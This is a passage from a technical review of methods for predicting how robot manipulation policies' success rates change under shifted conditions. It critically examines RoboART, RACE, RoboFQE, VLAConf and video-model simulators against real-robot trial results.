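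ATC often worked well. With negative entropy as the score, Garg and colleagues found that its average error, the gap between predicted and true accuracy, was under one point for new photographs of ImageNet's categories and about four points for artificially corrupted images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. The error was larger when familiar categories contained unfamiliar kinds of things, as when a classifier learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. Across four datasets of this type, the average error was between 7 and 18 points, compared with 4 to 10 points when the kinds were familiar but the images had changed. For a robot, the nearest equivalent to an unfamiliar breed is a new object of a familiar type.

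Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work for every shift. Even someone who knew everything about the old inputs and their labels, and exactly how often each input occurs in the new condition, could not determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy there. That requires an assumption about the shift that leaves only one possible relation between the new inputs and their labels.

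Their example uses two overlapping bell curves, but invented numbers can illustrate the same point more simply. A classifier inspects machine parts, half of which have a scratch. A bright line appears in the images of 90% of scratched parts and 40% of unscratched ones, and the classifier calls a part scratched whenever it detects a line. It is right 75% of the time, and 65% of images contain a line. In a new factory, 80% of images contain one.

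The extra lines could come from a label shift, in which more parts have scratches but scratched and sound parts each look the same as before. Scratched parts must then make up 80% of the total, and accuracy rises to 84%. The lines could also come from a covariate shift, in which images with lines are more common but the chance that such an image shows a scratched part is still 69%. Accuracy then falls to 73%. The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so a method that predicts accuracy correctly in one case must be wrong in the other.

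For a robot, the outcome of the attempt plays the role of the label. Pictures of a new scene can at best show how often each kind of view will occur, but the success rate for a given view may also have changed. Every predictor that relies on pictures therefore depends on an assumption, stated or not, about this success rate. Garg and colleagues identify one situation in which ATC's assumption holds exactly. In a simple model, the classifier relies on one reliable feature and one that only tends to accompany the right label. ATC predicts accuracy correctly if only the second feature's link to the label changes, but it can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature's range narrows.

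Some evidence from classifiers suggests that distance carries information that confidence misses. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) adds a check to ATC that counts an image as an error, however confident the classifier is, if its average distance from the 25 nearest training images in the classifier's embedding space exceeds the 99th percentile for validation images. With a separate distance threshold for each category, the check reduced ATC's prediction error by a median of 30%. The gain was largest under severe shifts. For classifiers trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers, a single distance threshold cut the average prediction error from 50 points to 17.

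The check made predictions slightly worse for animals photographed by automatic cameras, where the validation set lacked some species. It can also be too pessimistic. For classifiers trained on photographs and tested on paintings, sketches and cartoons, the error was still 26 points, and the paper suggests that the check rejects too many images because it treats every distant one as a mistake. RoboART treats distant images the same way, but its threshold for a policy with 65% nominal success is the 65th percentile rather than the 99th, so it counts many more images as distant.

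### Twelve changes on a real robot

Since the nominal data can't confirm the assumption, RoboART's case depends on its hardware experiment. Majumdar and colleagues tested two policies for grasping objects, each with a nominal success rate of about 65% over 30 trials. The "hybrid" policy outputs a single point for a conventional motion planner to reach when it is far from an object, and a dense sequence of movements when it is close. The "vanilla" policy always outputs movement sequences. Its embedding has about 264,000 numbers, compared with 512 for the hybrid's.

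The twelve factors were red, green and blue light, red, green and blue table surfaces, four added objects (a black trash can, a white one, a laptop and a candle), a person near the table, and a new table height. RoboART made each prediction from 100 edited images. The researchers then physically set up every condition and ran at least 20 trials per policy in each, for a total of more than 500.

The Spearman correlation between predicted and measured success was 0.8 for the hybrid policy and 0.7 for the vanilla one. The average error was 10 points for the hybrid and 19 for the vanilla, which Majumdar and colleagues consider roughly the noise to expect from 20 trials. RoboART correctly predicted that the hybrid would tolerate the added objects and the person, do somewhat worse under new lighting and table colours, and do much worse at the new table height. It also correctly predicted that blue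 light and the table height would hurt the vanilla policy more than the hybrid. The ranking was good enough to be useful, and the team used it to choose conditions for collecting more training data.

These results depend on the number of neighbours $k$ and the size of the reference set. Majumdar and colleagues used different values for the two policies. They also report the scores for many other combinations, so readers can see what the results would have been if each policy had used the other's settings.

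| Settings | Hybrid: Spearman | Hybrid: error (points) | Vanilla: Spearman | Vanilla: error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=5$, 3,000 reference images (used for the hybrid) | 0.78 | 10 | 0.52 | 21 |
| $k=10$, 500 reference images (used for the vanilla) | 0.56 | 19 | 0.71 | 19 |

Swapping the settings lowered both correlations to between 0.5 and 0.6 and nearly doubled the hybrid's average error. Over all the combinations, the hybrid's correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 and its error from 10 to 23 points. The vanilla policy's error stayed between 19 and 25 points, but its correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.75. The hybrid did best with a large reference set and a small $k$, while the vanilla policy did better with either a small reference set or a large $k$. Majumdar and colleagues attribute this difference to the size of the vanilla policy's embedding.

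The paper doesn't explain its choice of headline settings. Each gives the lowest error reported for its policy, so the headline scores are probably somewhat better than a new user should expect. Someone with a new policy and no shifted trials would have no obvious way to choose settings, because the threshold makes every combination match the nominal success rate.

### Real images in place of edited ones

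Majumdar and colleagues also tested the distance measure without any editing. They calculated anomaly rates from the real first images of the 20 or so trials in each condition and compared the resulting predictions with the outcomes of the same trials. The Spearman correlation was 0.6 for the hybrid policy, with an average error of 20 points, and 0.8 for the vanilla policy, with an average error of 21 points.

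For the hybrid policy, real images gave worse predictions than edited ones, even though they came from the very attempts whose outcomes were being predicted. With the same settings as in the real-image test ($k=10$ and 3,000 reference images), edited images gave an error of 12 points and a correlation of 0.78. Majumdar and colleagues note that 20 images make a noisier estimate than 100. As a rough calculation, if the errors are bell-shaped and independent, the smaller sample should raise the average error from 12 points to about 14, which is still well below the 20 seen with real images. Chance could account for the rest, since there are only twelve conditions. The edited images may also have worked well partly for reasons other than realism. The lighting instructions, for example, specify an "extremely intense" colour, and an exaggerated edit could compensate for a distance measure that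 reacts too weakly.

The vanilla policy's results on real images are not a clean test, because the researchers adjusted the threshold after seeing them. With the threshold set in the normal way, from 70 validation images, RoboART flagged most images in every shifted condition. The researchers judged this too conservative and recalculated the threshold as if the nominal success rate were 80% instead of 65%, which moved it from the 47th to the 57th smallest of the 70 scores. They suggest that the small validation set and the huge embedding made the original threshold unreliable, which is plausible. But the rule is supposed to make the predicted nominal success rate match the actual one, and after the adjustment the prediction is 80%. Without hardware results, it would be hard to know whether a threshold that flags nearly everything is too strict or whether the policy really does fail nearly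 everywhere.

### Unrealistic edits

The edited images differ from real ones in ways that could make the predicted drop too large or too small. The lighting edits change colours but don't move the shadows. When the editing model adds an object to both camera views, the object's shape and position don't match between them, so the policy receives a pair of images that no physical scene could produce. The resulting distance may partly reflect this mismatch. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes a possible remedy, which is to edit only the overhead image and have a video model generate the other cameras' views from it.

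The edit for table height is the crudest. The editing model changes the colour of the mat, and the researchers then enlarge the part of the image that shows the table. If the raised table in the hardware trials wasn't the same colour as the edited mat, the prediction mixes the effects of height and colour. This matters because table height is the method's most striking success.

The wording of the instruction also determines how strong an edit is. A prediction for "intense blue light" applies to the shade of blue in the edited images, and the lamp on site may be weaker. The camera can widen the gap between the edit and the real conditions. Automatic exposure in Cowling's cameras seems to have offset most of a large fall in room light, so an edit that simply darkened the picture would have exaggerated the change in the policy's input.

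Editing may also leave faint traces in the generated images that increase their distance from photographs even when the visible change is harmless. An engineer could check for this by using the editing model to reproduce nominal images without meaningful changes. If the nominal success rate is 65%, about 35% of the copies should exceed the threshold. A much higher share would mean that editing alone produces a predicted drop.

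### Anomalies without failures, and failures without anomalies

Even a perfect edit can give a wrong prediction, because an unfamiliar image doesn't always lead to a failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) compares several runtime monitors, which try to detect a failing attempt while it is in progress. One of them is PCA-kmeans. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes this type of detector as compressing the embedding space, then measuring an embedding's distance from the nearest of a few cluster centres. On a sorting task, PCA-kmeans raised an alarm in 93% of the failed runs, but also in 80% of the successful ones.

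If half of all runs succeeded, counting every alarm as a failure would give a predicted success rate of about 14%. Another detector in the same comparison caught only 57% of the failures but raised false alarms in 23% of the successes. Its predicted success rate would be 60%, which is much closer to the true rate because its missed failures and false alarms partly cancel. A detector that misses many failures can therefore still predict the overall success rate fairly well.

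Using examples of failure can reduce false alarms. The distance baselines in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* take an observation's distance to successful runs and subtract its distance to failed ones, so an image equally far from both scores zero. RoboART measures only the distance to nominal data and gives the same image a high score. However, using failures requires recording them first, and failures from one condition may not resemble those in another.

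Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, studied OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, in a simulated benchmark where covering part of the camera's view cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear classifier on the policy's internal activations to recognise the steps just before a failure. Within failed runs, such a step scored higher than a randomly chosen other step 97% of the time, but only 69% of the time when they applied the same classifier to failures caused by a jittering camera. The classifier also raised more than three separate warnings in an average run with no visual disturbance. The activations clearly contained information about failure, but ordering steps well within failed runs did not provide a warning threshold that worked elsewhere. The training and test data shared tasks, starting positions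 and a random seed, so even the 97% may not hold for independent runs.

The opposite error occurs when a change affects the outcome but not the image. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an object that becomes heavier but looks the same. The anomaly rate stays at its nominal level, so RoboART predicts no drop, even if the robot can no longer lift the object. A worn gripper or a more slippery surface could have the same effect. Better image editing or a better distance measure can't fix this.

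Some problems become visible only after the attempt has begun. A new object may not matter until the arm has to move around it, and small errors can build up until the robot reaches a position absent from its training data. RoboART uses only the first image, so it misses both problems. Majumdar and colleagues propose editing images from several moments of an attempt, but these images would still come from runs in nominal conditions, so they would not show where the policy's mistakes would have taken the robot under the new conditions.

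### Later use of the idea

No independent group appears to have repeated the RoboART experiment. The closest follow-up, *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025), shares an author with it. In this paper, Zha, Badithela and colleagues study how to choose which factor the next batch of training demonstrations should cover. They train several versions of a policy with increasing amounts of data for one factor or pair of factors, measure how success improves, and extend the curve to predict the benefit of more data. They then usually devote the whole data-collection budget to the factors with the largest predicted gain.

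Measuring success for every version takes many trials, so they also tried a substitute based on embeddings. For each first image from the target conditions, they find the training image whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity. They rescale these similarities to between 0 and 1 and average them. This method uses no threshold or conformal step, and its result is not a success rate. The experiment therefore tests whether embedding distance can guide a choice between factors, but not whether RoboART's predicted percentages are accurate. It also avoids the problems of image editing because it uses images collected in the target conditions.

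In simulation, choosing extra demonstrations by similarity worked about as well as choosing them by measured success. On a pick-and-place task, a diffusion policy reached 71% after 20 extra demonstrations chosen by similarity and 62% after 20 chosen by measured success. On a task that involved pulling a cube with a tool, 100 extra demonstrations gave 73% when chosen by similarity and 83% when chosen by measured success. Zha and colleagues write that the similarity method consistently beat the simpler strategies, but spreading the 100 demonstrations equally over all factors gave 79% on the cube task, which is higher than the similarity method's 73%.

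They describe the method as insensitive to $k$, the number of training images in the comparison. Most of their results support this, but on the cube task with 20 extra demonstrations, the final success rate was 74% with $k=1$, 42% with $k=5$ and 67% with $k=10$. RoboART's rankings also varied with $k$, so the choice of $k$ deserves more attention than either paper gives it in its main results.

The evidence from real robots is thinner. For $\pi_0$, Zha and colleagues used the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the input influences the action, as the embedding. Similarity identified the most valuable pair of factors in two of three tasks, though it sometimes misordered the remaining pairs. Two tasks had three pairs and the other had two, so random guessing would get at least two of the three tasks right about a third of the time. When they instead used the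 model's partly formed action as the embedding, similarity identified the least valuable pair in two tasks. The choice of which layer of a policy to measure can therefore also change the ranking.

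## Predicting from recorded data and the policy's own outputs

RoboART depends on an image-editing model that can produce a convincing picture of a raised table. Other predictors need no edited images because they use data that developers already have before testing a policy, such as demonstrations kept out of training, logs of earlier runs, and the numbers the policy computes while producing an action. Several groups have built predictors from this data, mostly to choose among checkpoints, the copies of a policy saved during training. Choosing a checkpoint means comparing many policies in one condition, so a score can be excellent for that purpose and still fail to predict how much one policy's performance will drop when a condition such as table height changes.

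### How an average hides a failure

The usual check during training is to feed the policy observations from held-out demonstrations and measure how far its actions are from the demonstrator's. The robot doesn't have to move, but the check has a weakness, because only a few moments in a demonstration matter much.

Suppose a demonstration has 200 steps and the gripper must close within 10 mm of a cup's handle. Policy A is 1 mm off at 199 steps and 15 mm off at the step where the gripper closes. Policy B is 2 mm off at every step. The mean squared error is about 2.1 mm² for A and 4 mm² for B, so A looks better, but it misses the handle, while B picks up the cup. The recorded observations after that step also show the demonstrator holding the cup, so A gets credit for carrying a cup it never picked up.

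Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, produced this effect on purpose by adding noise to the actions of a simulated policy that has to fit a lid on a box. One version spread a little noise over the whole run, and another added stronger noise only at bottlenecks, such as lining up the lid. The average error rose by about 2.5% in both versions. Over the same 50 starting scenes, success fell by 4 points with the spread-out noise and by 40 points with the concentrated noise.

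### Critical intervals

One remedy is to count errors only where precision matters. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to mark the stretches of each held-out demonstration video that involve contact, grasping, insertion or close alignment. The policies it evaluates predict a short sequence of actions at a time, and the robot often executes an average of overlapping predictions, so the metric averages them too. It also tolerates small differences in timing, since closing the gripper a moment late is usually harmless.

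The simulation experiments compared 27 versions of vision-language-action policies that differed in architecture, size, training time or amount of data. Lower error should go with higher success, so the ideal rank correlation between the two is −1. Critical Interval MSE reached −0.87, compared with −0.61 for plain error. Restricting plain error to the marked intervals gave −0.78, so most of the improvement comes from that restriction. The policy with the lowest Critical Interval MSE was also the most successful, while the policy with the lowest plain error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points lower. However, the plain-error baseline takes the median over time steps, which ignores brief mistakes, and the more usual mean might have scored differently.

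Huang and colleagues also tested three kinds of shift. The table gives the rank correlation between error and success in each.

| Condition | Plain error | Critical Interval MSE |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | −0.61 | −0.87 |
| Objects outside the training area | −0.77 | −0.88 |
| New background and table texture | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Unseen tasks | −0.36 | −0.69 |

Under visual changes, critical-interval error no longer ranks policies better than plain error does. However, the policy with the lowest critical-interval error was still within 1.4 points of the best, compared with 12.5 points for the policy with the lowest plain error. Many of the policies almost never succeeded under visual changes or on unseen tasks, which makes them hard to rank by any method.

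For each shift, the held-out demonstrations came from the shifted condition. To apply the method to a new table height, someone has to raise the table and record people doing the task there. The method avoids running the policy but still requires setting up the condition, which is often the part that takes the most effort. With the table already raised, 20 trials of a single policy would take perhaps another half hour. The method makes more sense for comparing dozens of policies, because the same demonstrations can be used for all of them.

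### RACE: a threshold and a running product

Kim and colleagues keep the whole demonstration but change how errors count. For each recorded observation, their method finds similar observations in the other held-out runs and measures how much the successful actions there differ from one another. A high quantile of those differences becomes the threshold $\eta_t$. The threshold is loose where successful runs vary, as when the arm moves through open space, and tight where they agree, as when it places an object. If the policy's action deviates from the recorded one by $\delta_t$, its score at that step is

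$$p_t=\exp\!\left(-\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\delta_t}{\eta_t}-1\right)\right).$$

A deviation within the threshold costs nothing, and one of twice the threshold gives 0.37. (The full method scores quantities such as translation and rotation separately, then combines them with a formula that favours the lowest.) The score for a run of $T$ steps averages a running product:

$$S=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \prod_{u=1}^{t}p_u .$$

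Because of the product, a bad step lowers the value of every step after it. A run of 100 steps with one deviation of twice the threshold scores 0.49 if the deviation happens at step 20 and 0.87 if it happens at step 80. This makes sense when early mistakes carry the robot away from the recorded path, but it makes less sense when a robot drops a cup just before the end, since that run has failed as completely as one where the robot never picked up the cup.

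In the main test, Kim and colleagues trained simulated policies on eight two-armed tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. They measured each checkpoint's success over 200 attempts. With ten held-out demonstrations per task, the RACE score had an average Spearman correlation of 0.83 with success. The correlation for validation loss, the training objective computed on held-out data, was 0.52. Its 95% interval ran from 0.01 to 0.93, so validation loss ranked checkpoints well in some cases and very badly in others.

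The gap between RACE and validation loss widened when the held-out recordings were not demonstrations. With successful runs of a separately trained policy, the correlation for validation loss fell to −0.10. With successful runs of that policy under added noise, it fell to −0.47, so the checkpoints with the best loss tended to be among the worst. RACE stayed at 0.79 and 0.78. These results show that RACE tolerates imperfect reference data. Because the checkpoints always ran under the same conditions, the results don't show whether RACE could rank checkpoints for a room with different lighting.

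A new user should probably expect somewhat lower correlations than the headline figures, which use settings tuned for each task. With one shared group of settings, the average correlation over all three sources of recordings fell from 0.80 to 0.69. Trials on a real arm support the general finding. Across three tasks and 900 trials with a diffusion policy, validation loss ranked the checkpoints backwards, while RACE agreed with measured success. Kim and colleagues state that the score gives a relative ranking and doesn't estimate a success rate.

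### The policy that never moved

Some failures don't show up in held-out demonstrations, however carefully one weights the errors. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared the held-out error of ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ with their success in 930 trials on a low-cost arm. The policies were trained to put a green ball in a basket, using between 12 and 200 demonstrations. Diffusion Policy was trained both on the full recordings and on recordings without the idle moments before the demonstrator first moved. Among the five resulting configurations at 200 demonstrations, error and success had a rank correlation of +0.90, whereas a useful metric should give a negative correlation. The configuration with the lowest error, Diffusion Policy with the idle moments left in, succeeded in 3 of 110 trials.

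In 96% of its trials the arm never left its resting position. SmolVLA had the same problem in 47% of trials. A demonstration can't contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moves eventually. Worse, the idle frames at the start of a recording reward a policy for staying still. Cutting them from the training data took four matched versions of Diffusion Policy from 2 successes in 40 trials to 34 in 70, while their held-out error got slightly worse. (The trimmed and untrimmed policies faced different held-out frames, so their errors aren't strictly comparable.)

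Some of the reversed ranking comes from how Cowling measured error. Errors grow as a policy predicts further ahead, and the comparison covers 100 steps for ACT but only 24 for Diffusion Policy. SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ can be compared more fairly because both cover 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73%. Among trials in which the arm started moving, the rates were 71% and 73%, so held-out error was quite informative about success once the arm was moving.

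Within ACT, error and success had a correlation of −0.88, but the number of demonstrations could explain it. Policies trained on more demonstrations had both lower error and higher success, and Cowling calculates that this effect alone would produce a correlation of about −0.89. Among ACT policies trained on the same demonstrations, error and success were not correlated, so an engineer who already knew how much data each policy had would have learned nothing more from the error.

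Validation loss was a worse guide than action error for Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA. Both are trained to remove noise added to demonstrated actions, and the loss measures how well they do this at every noise level. During training, the loss on held-out demonstrations rose to between two and five times its starting value, while the error of the actions the policies produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run after a tenth of the training schedule.

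The trials also accidentally took place under dimmer light than the demonstrations, at 117 to 394 lux against roughly 500. When Cowling ran some of the same Diffusion Policy checkpoints in brighter light, the arm started moving in 16 of 50 trials, up from 2 of 50. In Cowling's separate camera experiment, an even larger fall in light had hardly changed success, so the effect of dimming seems to depend heavily on the policy. The held-out demonstrations all came from the brighter recordings, so a policy's error on them does not change with the light in the room. Similarly, any score that uses only nominal recordings implies a drop of zero for every factor.

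### Value estimates from logged runs

Held-out error compares actions but not their consequences. Off-policy evaluation tries to account for those consequences. It uses logs of runs by other policies or by people, and a record of which runs succeeded, to estimate how well a policy would perform.

In 2019, Irpan and colleagues tried to predict from recorded data how well policies would grasp objects using camera images. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that two established approaches struggled with images. One reweights logged runs by how likely the new policy was to take the same actions, and the other learns a model of how the scene responds. Irpan and colleagues instead treated evaluation as a classification problem, in which a good policy should favour actions that leave success possible. Their score predicted how grasping policies trained in simulation would perform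 relative to one another on a real robot, but it didn't estimate the policies' success rates.

RoboFQE does aim at the rate itself. It learns a function $Q(o,a)$ that estimates the value of taking action $a$ after observation $o$ and following the policy under evaluation from then on. At the last step of a logged run, the learning target is simply 1 for success or 0 for failure. At every earlier step, the target is

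$$y_t=\gamma\,Q\big(o_{t+1},\,\pi(o_{t+1})\big),$$

where $\pi(o_{t+1})$ is the action that the policy would take next. The next observation comes from the log, but the action comes from the policy, which is how the estimate can differ from the average result of the logged runs. Repeated fitting carries the outcomes back from the ends of the runs to their first images. The final estimate is the average of $Q$ over the starting images, using the policy's own first actions. The discount $\gamma$ makes slow successes count for less, and with $\gamma=1$ the estimate is a predicted success rate.

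Deng and colleagues tested this on a real arm that had to stack coloured blocks. The logs contained 150 demonstrations and 100 runs of a policy that wasn't being evaluated. A vision-language model labelled each run as a success or failure and was correct in 83% of cases. The three policies being evaluated succeeded in 33%, 58.5% and 81% of trials. RoboFQE's estimates had an average relative error of 7.5%, and the reported squared error corresponds to roughly five percentage points. That is impressive for a method that never runs the policy, but the logs and trials all came from one setting, with the same blocks and cameras.

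In four groups of simulated tasks, the relative error in discounted value was between 2% and 6%. Discounted value can be far from the success rate. In the group with the longest tasks, a policy with 43% success had a discounted value of only 0.029.

Deng and colleagues also tested RoboFQE under a shift in environment, using the CALVIN benchmark, which has four simulated environments and chains of five instructions. Their logs came from three of the environments, and the policy, X-VLA, ran in the fourth. RoboFQE estimated that X-VLA would complete the first instruction 95% of the time, and the measured rate was 96%. It also estimated that X-VLA would complete an average of 3.61 instructions per chain, but the measured average was 4.32.

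That is limited evidence for predicting a drop. X-VLA did very well in the new environment, so there may have been hardly any drop to predict, and the comparison doesn't include its performance in the three familiar environments. A simpler estimate would also have been more accurate. Applying RoboFQE's own 95% for the first instruction to each of the next four gives an expected average of 4.30.

RoboFQE's known failures are more worrying under shifted conditions. When Deng and colleagues added a policy that acts at random and never succeeds, RoboFQE gave it positive values, in some cases higher than those of trained policies. The logs contained no similar actions, so the value function was extrapolating. A policy facing a raised table may well behave in ways the logs don't cover, and the estimate could then be too high in the conditions where performance drops most. Estimates are also less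 accurate when the logs contain only successful demonstrations. Removing the 25 imperfect runs per task from the simulated logs raised the relative error to 19–31%.

By default, the estimate averages over starting images in the logs, so changing the lamp won't affect it unless someone supplies images of the scene under the new lamp. Even then, the function has learned how attempts turn out only under the old lamp.

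### Confidence before the run starts

A policy's outputs might indicate its confidence. Some vision-language-action models choose each action from a fixed list and give every option a probability, which is a natural measure of confidence. Others, including $\pi_{0.5}$, generate continuous movements and provide no such probabilities. For these models, *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) computes a score from the policy's internal activations, both before and during the run.

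Like the embedding distances in RoboART, the score measures how familiar an observation is, but it comes from a small network trained to reproduce random labels. Each step of each successful demonstration receives a random list of +1s and −1s, and the network learns to output that list from the policy's activations at that step. If a situation occurs only once, the network can learn its list exactly. If it occurs 100 times with 100 different lists, the best the network can do is output their average, which is close to zero. The average squared output falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of occurrences, so a large output means the situation was rare in the demonstrations.

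To turn this score $u$ into a probability of success, the researchers fit two numbers, $\alpha\ge 0$ and $\beta$, to runs with known outcomes:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha u-\beta}} .$$

They refit them for each group of shifted tasks using that group's outcomes, so the average prediction in a shifted condition will automatically be close to the measured success rate, as RoboART's is in nominal conditions.

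The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), allows a stricter check, with lower scores being better. Always predicting a condition's success rate $p$ gives a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. The table compares this baseline with VLAConf's results for one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, in four simulated shifts.

| What changed | Success rate | Always predicting that rate | VLAConf before the run | VLAConf during the run |
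|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 64.7% | 0.228 | 0.226 | 0.050 |
| Positions | 56.5% | 0.246 | 0.241 | 0.051 |
| Lighting | 34.6% | 0.226 | 0.232 | 0.035 |
| Background | 50.1% | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.061 |

Before the run, the score adds almost no information beyond the average success rate. A rival method that uses action probabilities and averages over rewordings of the instruction did no better at that stage. Scores during the run are far lower, but the comparison may overstate the improvement. Huang and colleagues evaluate confidence halfway through the run, and for a successful run they define halfway by when it succeeded. The portion of the run used for the score can therefore depend on the outcome, and they acknowledge that such results are retrospective.

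On a real arm, VLAConf's Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271 for three tasks. Always predicting each task's measured success rate would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. That baseline has a slight advantage because the exact success rate isn't known in advance, but there is no evidence here that the confidence score helped.

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) separate two questions that a confidence score tends to mix up: whether the scene is unfamiliar and whether the run will fail. They used OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks with seven kinds of shift, and always tested on a task left out of training. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using only the first observation and instruction, a classifier trained on examples of these shifts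 distinguished shifted from nominal scenes with an AUC of 0.945 and identified the kind of shift correctly 91% of the time. Distance to the nearest nominal example, which needs no shifted examples, reached an AUC of 0.82.

Predicting failure was much harder. A model that used only the inferred kind of shift reached 0.67. One that also used the policy's actions and activations reached 0.69 after ten actions, 0.77 after 30 and 0.85 after 60, so most of the useful information appeared only once the robot was moving. The early-warning study by Mahato and Ren also based its warnings on activations during the run.

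The first observation still carried some information. According to Zhu and colleagues' counts, 51% of runs failed when the classifier had flagged the scene as shifted, compared with 21% when it had missed the shift. Camera changes, which it always detected, had the highest failure rate, at 77.5%, while layout changes, which it detected 61% of the time, had the lowest, at 27.5%. These results modestly support using unfamiliarity to rank factors. The detection rate would be a poor estimate of the failure rate itself, since it is more than 20 points too high for both kinds of change.

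### From ranking policies to predicting a drop

The table sorts these methods by what their tests compared and by what a user would have to collect in a new condition.

| Method | What the tests compared | Deployment shift tested | Needed from the new condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Interval MSE | Different policies in the same condition | Yes | Demonstrations |
| RACE | Checkpoints in the same condition | No | Successful runs or demonstrations |
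| RoboFQE | Estimated and measured performance | One new simulated environment | Images of the starting scenes |
| VLAConf | Individual runs in the same condition | Yes | Runs with known outcomes |
| VLA-Scope | Individual runs under seven kinds of shift | Yes | Runs with known outcomes, for training on that kind of shift |

A policy's error on recorded demonstrations can rise for reasons unrelated to success, so turning a ranking score into a drop predictor by comparing the error in both conditions can mislead. In real-robot tests by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, different people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations for two of the tasks. The correlations for those tasks were weaker and less consistent, and for pulling out a plug in new environments, the rank correlation across four policies had the wrong sign, at +0.40. A policy can differ from a new demonstrator's style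 and still do the task. If a different person records the demonstrations at the raised table, some of the apparent drop may come from that person's way of reaching.

Work on vision encoders, the parts of policies that turn images into features, also ranks designs without predicting a drop for each factor. In 2023, Burns and colleagues compared 15 pretrained vision models under changes in lighting and texture and with added distracting objects. Among the vision transformers, those whose attention best separated objects from their background tended to produce the most robust policies, and this segmentation score was a better guide to robustness than ImageNet accuracy. The score can help in choosing an encoder before training the policy, but each encoder has only one, so it can't give separate predictions for a new lamp and a new table.

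One small test in Cowling's study holds the policies fixed and varies the condition. The ten test positions of the green ball lay at different distances from the nearest ball in the training data. The two positions furthest from any ball in the smallest training set, at 60 mm and 38 mm, had the lowest success rates over all the trials (22% and 25%), and a position only 9 mm away had the highest (45%). The rank correlation between distance and success, calculated within each training-set size and then averaged, was −0.26, which could be chance. It was strongest with 12 demonstrations, at −0.53, and had disappeared with 200, when every position had a training example within about 10 mm. Measuring the distance to the nearest training example may give some warning where training data are sparse, but with ten positions Cowling can't separate distance from other features of the layout, such as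 a ball partly out of the camera's view.

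## Predicting from simulated runs in altered scenes

An engineer can measure how far a ball lies from the training examples before the arm moves, but the robot's success also depends on how the policy reacts to its own mistakes. Neither a first image nor a recording of someone else's run shows those reactions. Suppose a new tablecloth adds 2 mm of aiming error every second (all the numbers here are invented). If the policy corrects half of its accumulated error each second, the error levels off at about 4 mm and the gripper still reaches the cup. If each error instead brings the arm into positions the policy handles worse, so that the error also grows by a fifth every second, the arm is 33 mm off after eight seconds, even though the first image is the same in both cases.

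A simulated rollout can tell the two apart. The policy $\pi$ chooses an action from the current observation, and a simulator $W$ produces the next observation from both:

$$a_t=\pi(o_t),\qquad o_{t+1}=W(o_t,a_t).$$

Repeating this until the task ends lets errors build up and also lets the policy recover from them, for example by trying again after a missed grasp. Someone watching the rollout can see how the task failed, which an anomaly score can't show. The weakness is that the simulator's errors also carry over into later steps, along with the policy's.

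### Physics simulators

The older kind of simulator is a physics engine, which takes three-dimensional models of the robot and the objects, calculates forces and contacts, and draws the result. In 2024, Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, which applied this method to policies trained only on real recordings. They ran the policies in simulated copies of scenes from real evaluations and devised MMRV to compare the simulated success rates with the real ones.

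Building the simulated copies takes a lot of work. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes experts spending months making simulated images resemble the real camera's, and someone also has to find or make a model of every object. Cloth and liquids are especially hard to simulate. Newer projects aim to reduce the labour. PolaRiS (2025) turns real scenes into simulated ones for testing generalist policies, and SimFoundry (2026) automates scene generation.

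Once a simulated scene exists, raising the table or doubling an object's weight only requires changing a number. The simulator applies physics to each run, so a cup that the gripper misses stays on the table. But a working simulation can still predict the performance drop inaccurately, as Morgan and colleagues found when they compared Colosseum V2 with a real arm.

### A video model as the simulator

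The Gemini Robotics Team replaced the physics engine with Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model. They trained it further on robot recordings to predict future camera images from the current ones and a series of planned robot poses. Their two-armed robot has four cameras (overhead, side and one on each wrist), and the model generates all four views as tiles of one picture to keep them consistent.

To test a shifted condition, the team edit a nominal overhead image from a written description, using the image-editing model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. If the edit adds a new object to pick up, they also change the robot's instruction. A second version of Veo 2 then generates the other three views to match the edited image. The policy, a vision-language-action model, plans one second of motion, and the video model generates the outcome. These two steps repeat until the video is eight seconds long. A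 person then watches it and marks it as a success or a failure.

The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. In nominal conditions, they compared eight checkpoints over 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some of the instructions were rephrased, contained typing errors or were in Spanish. The predicted rates ranked the checkpoints accurately and correlated closely with the real rates, but were lower than the real rates.

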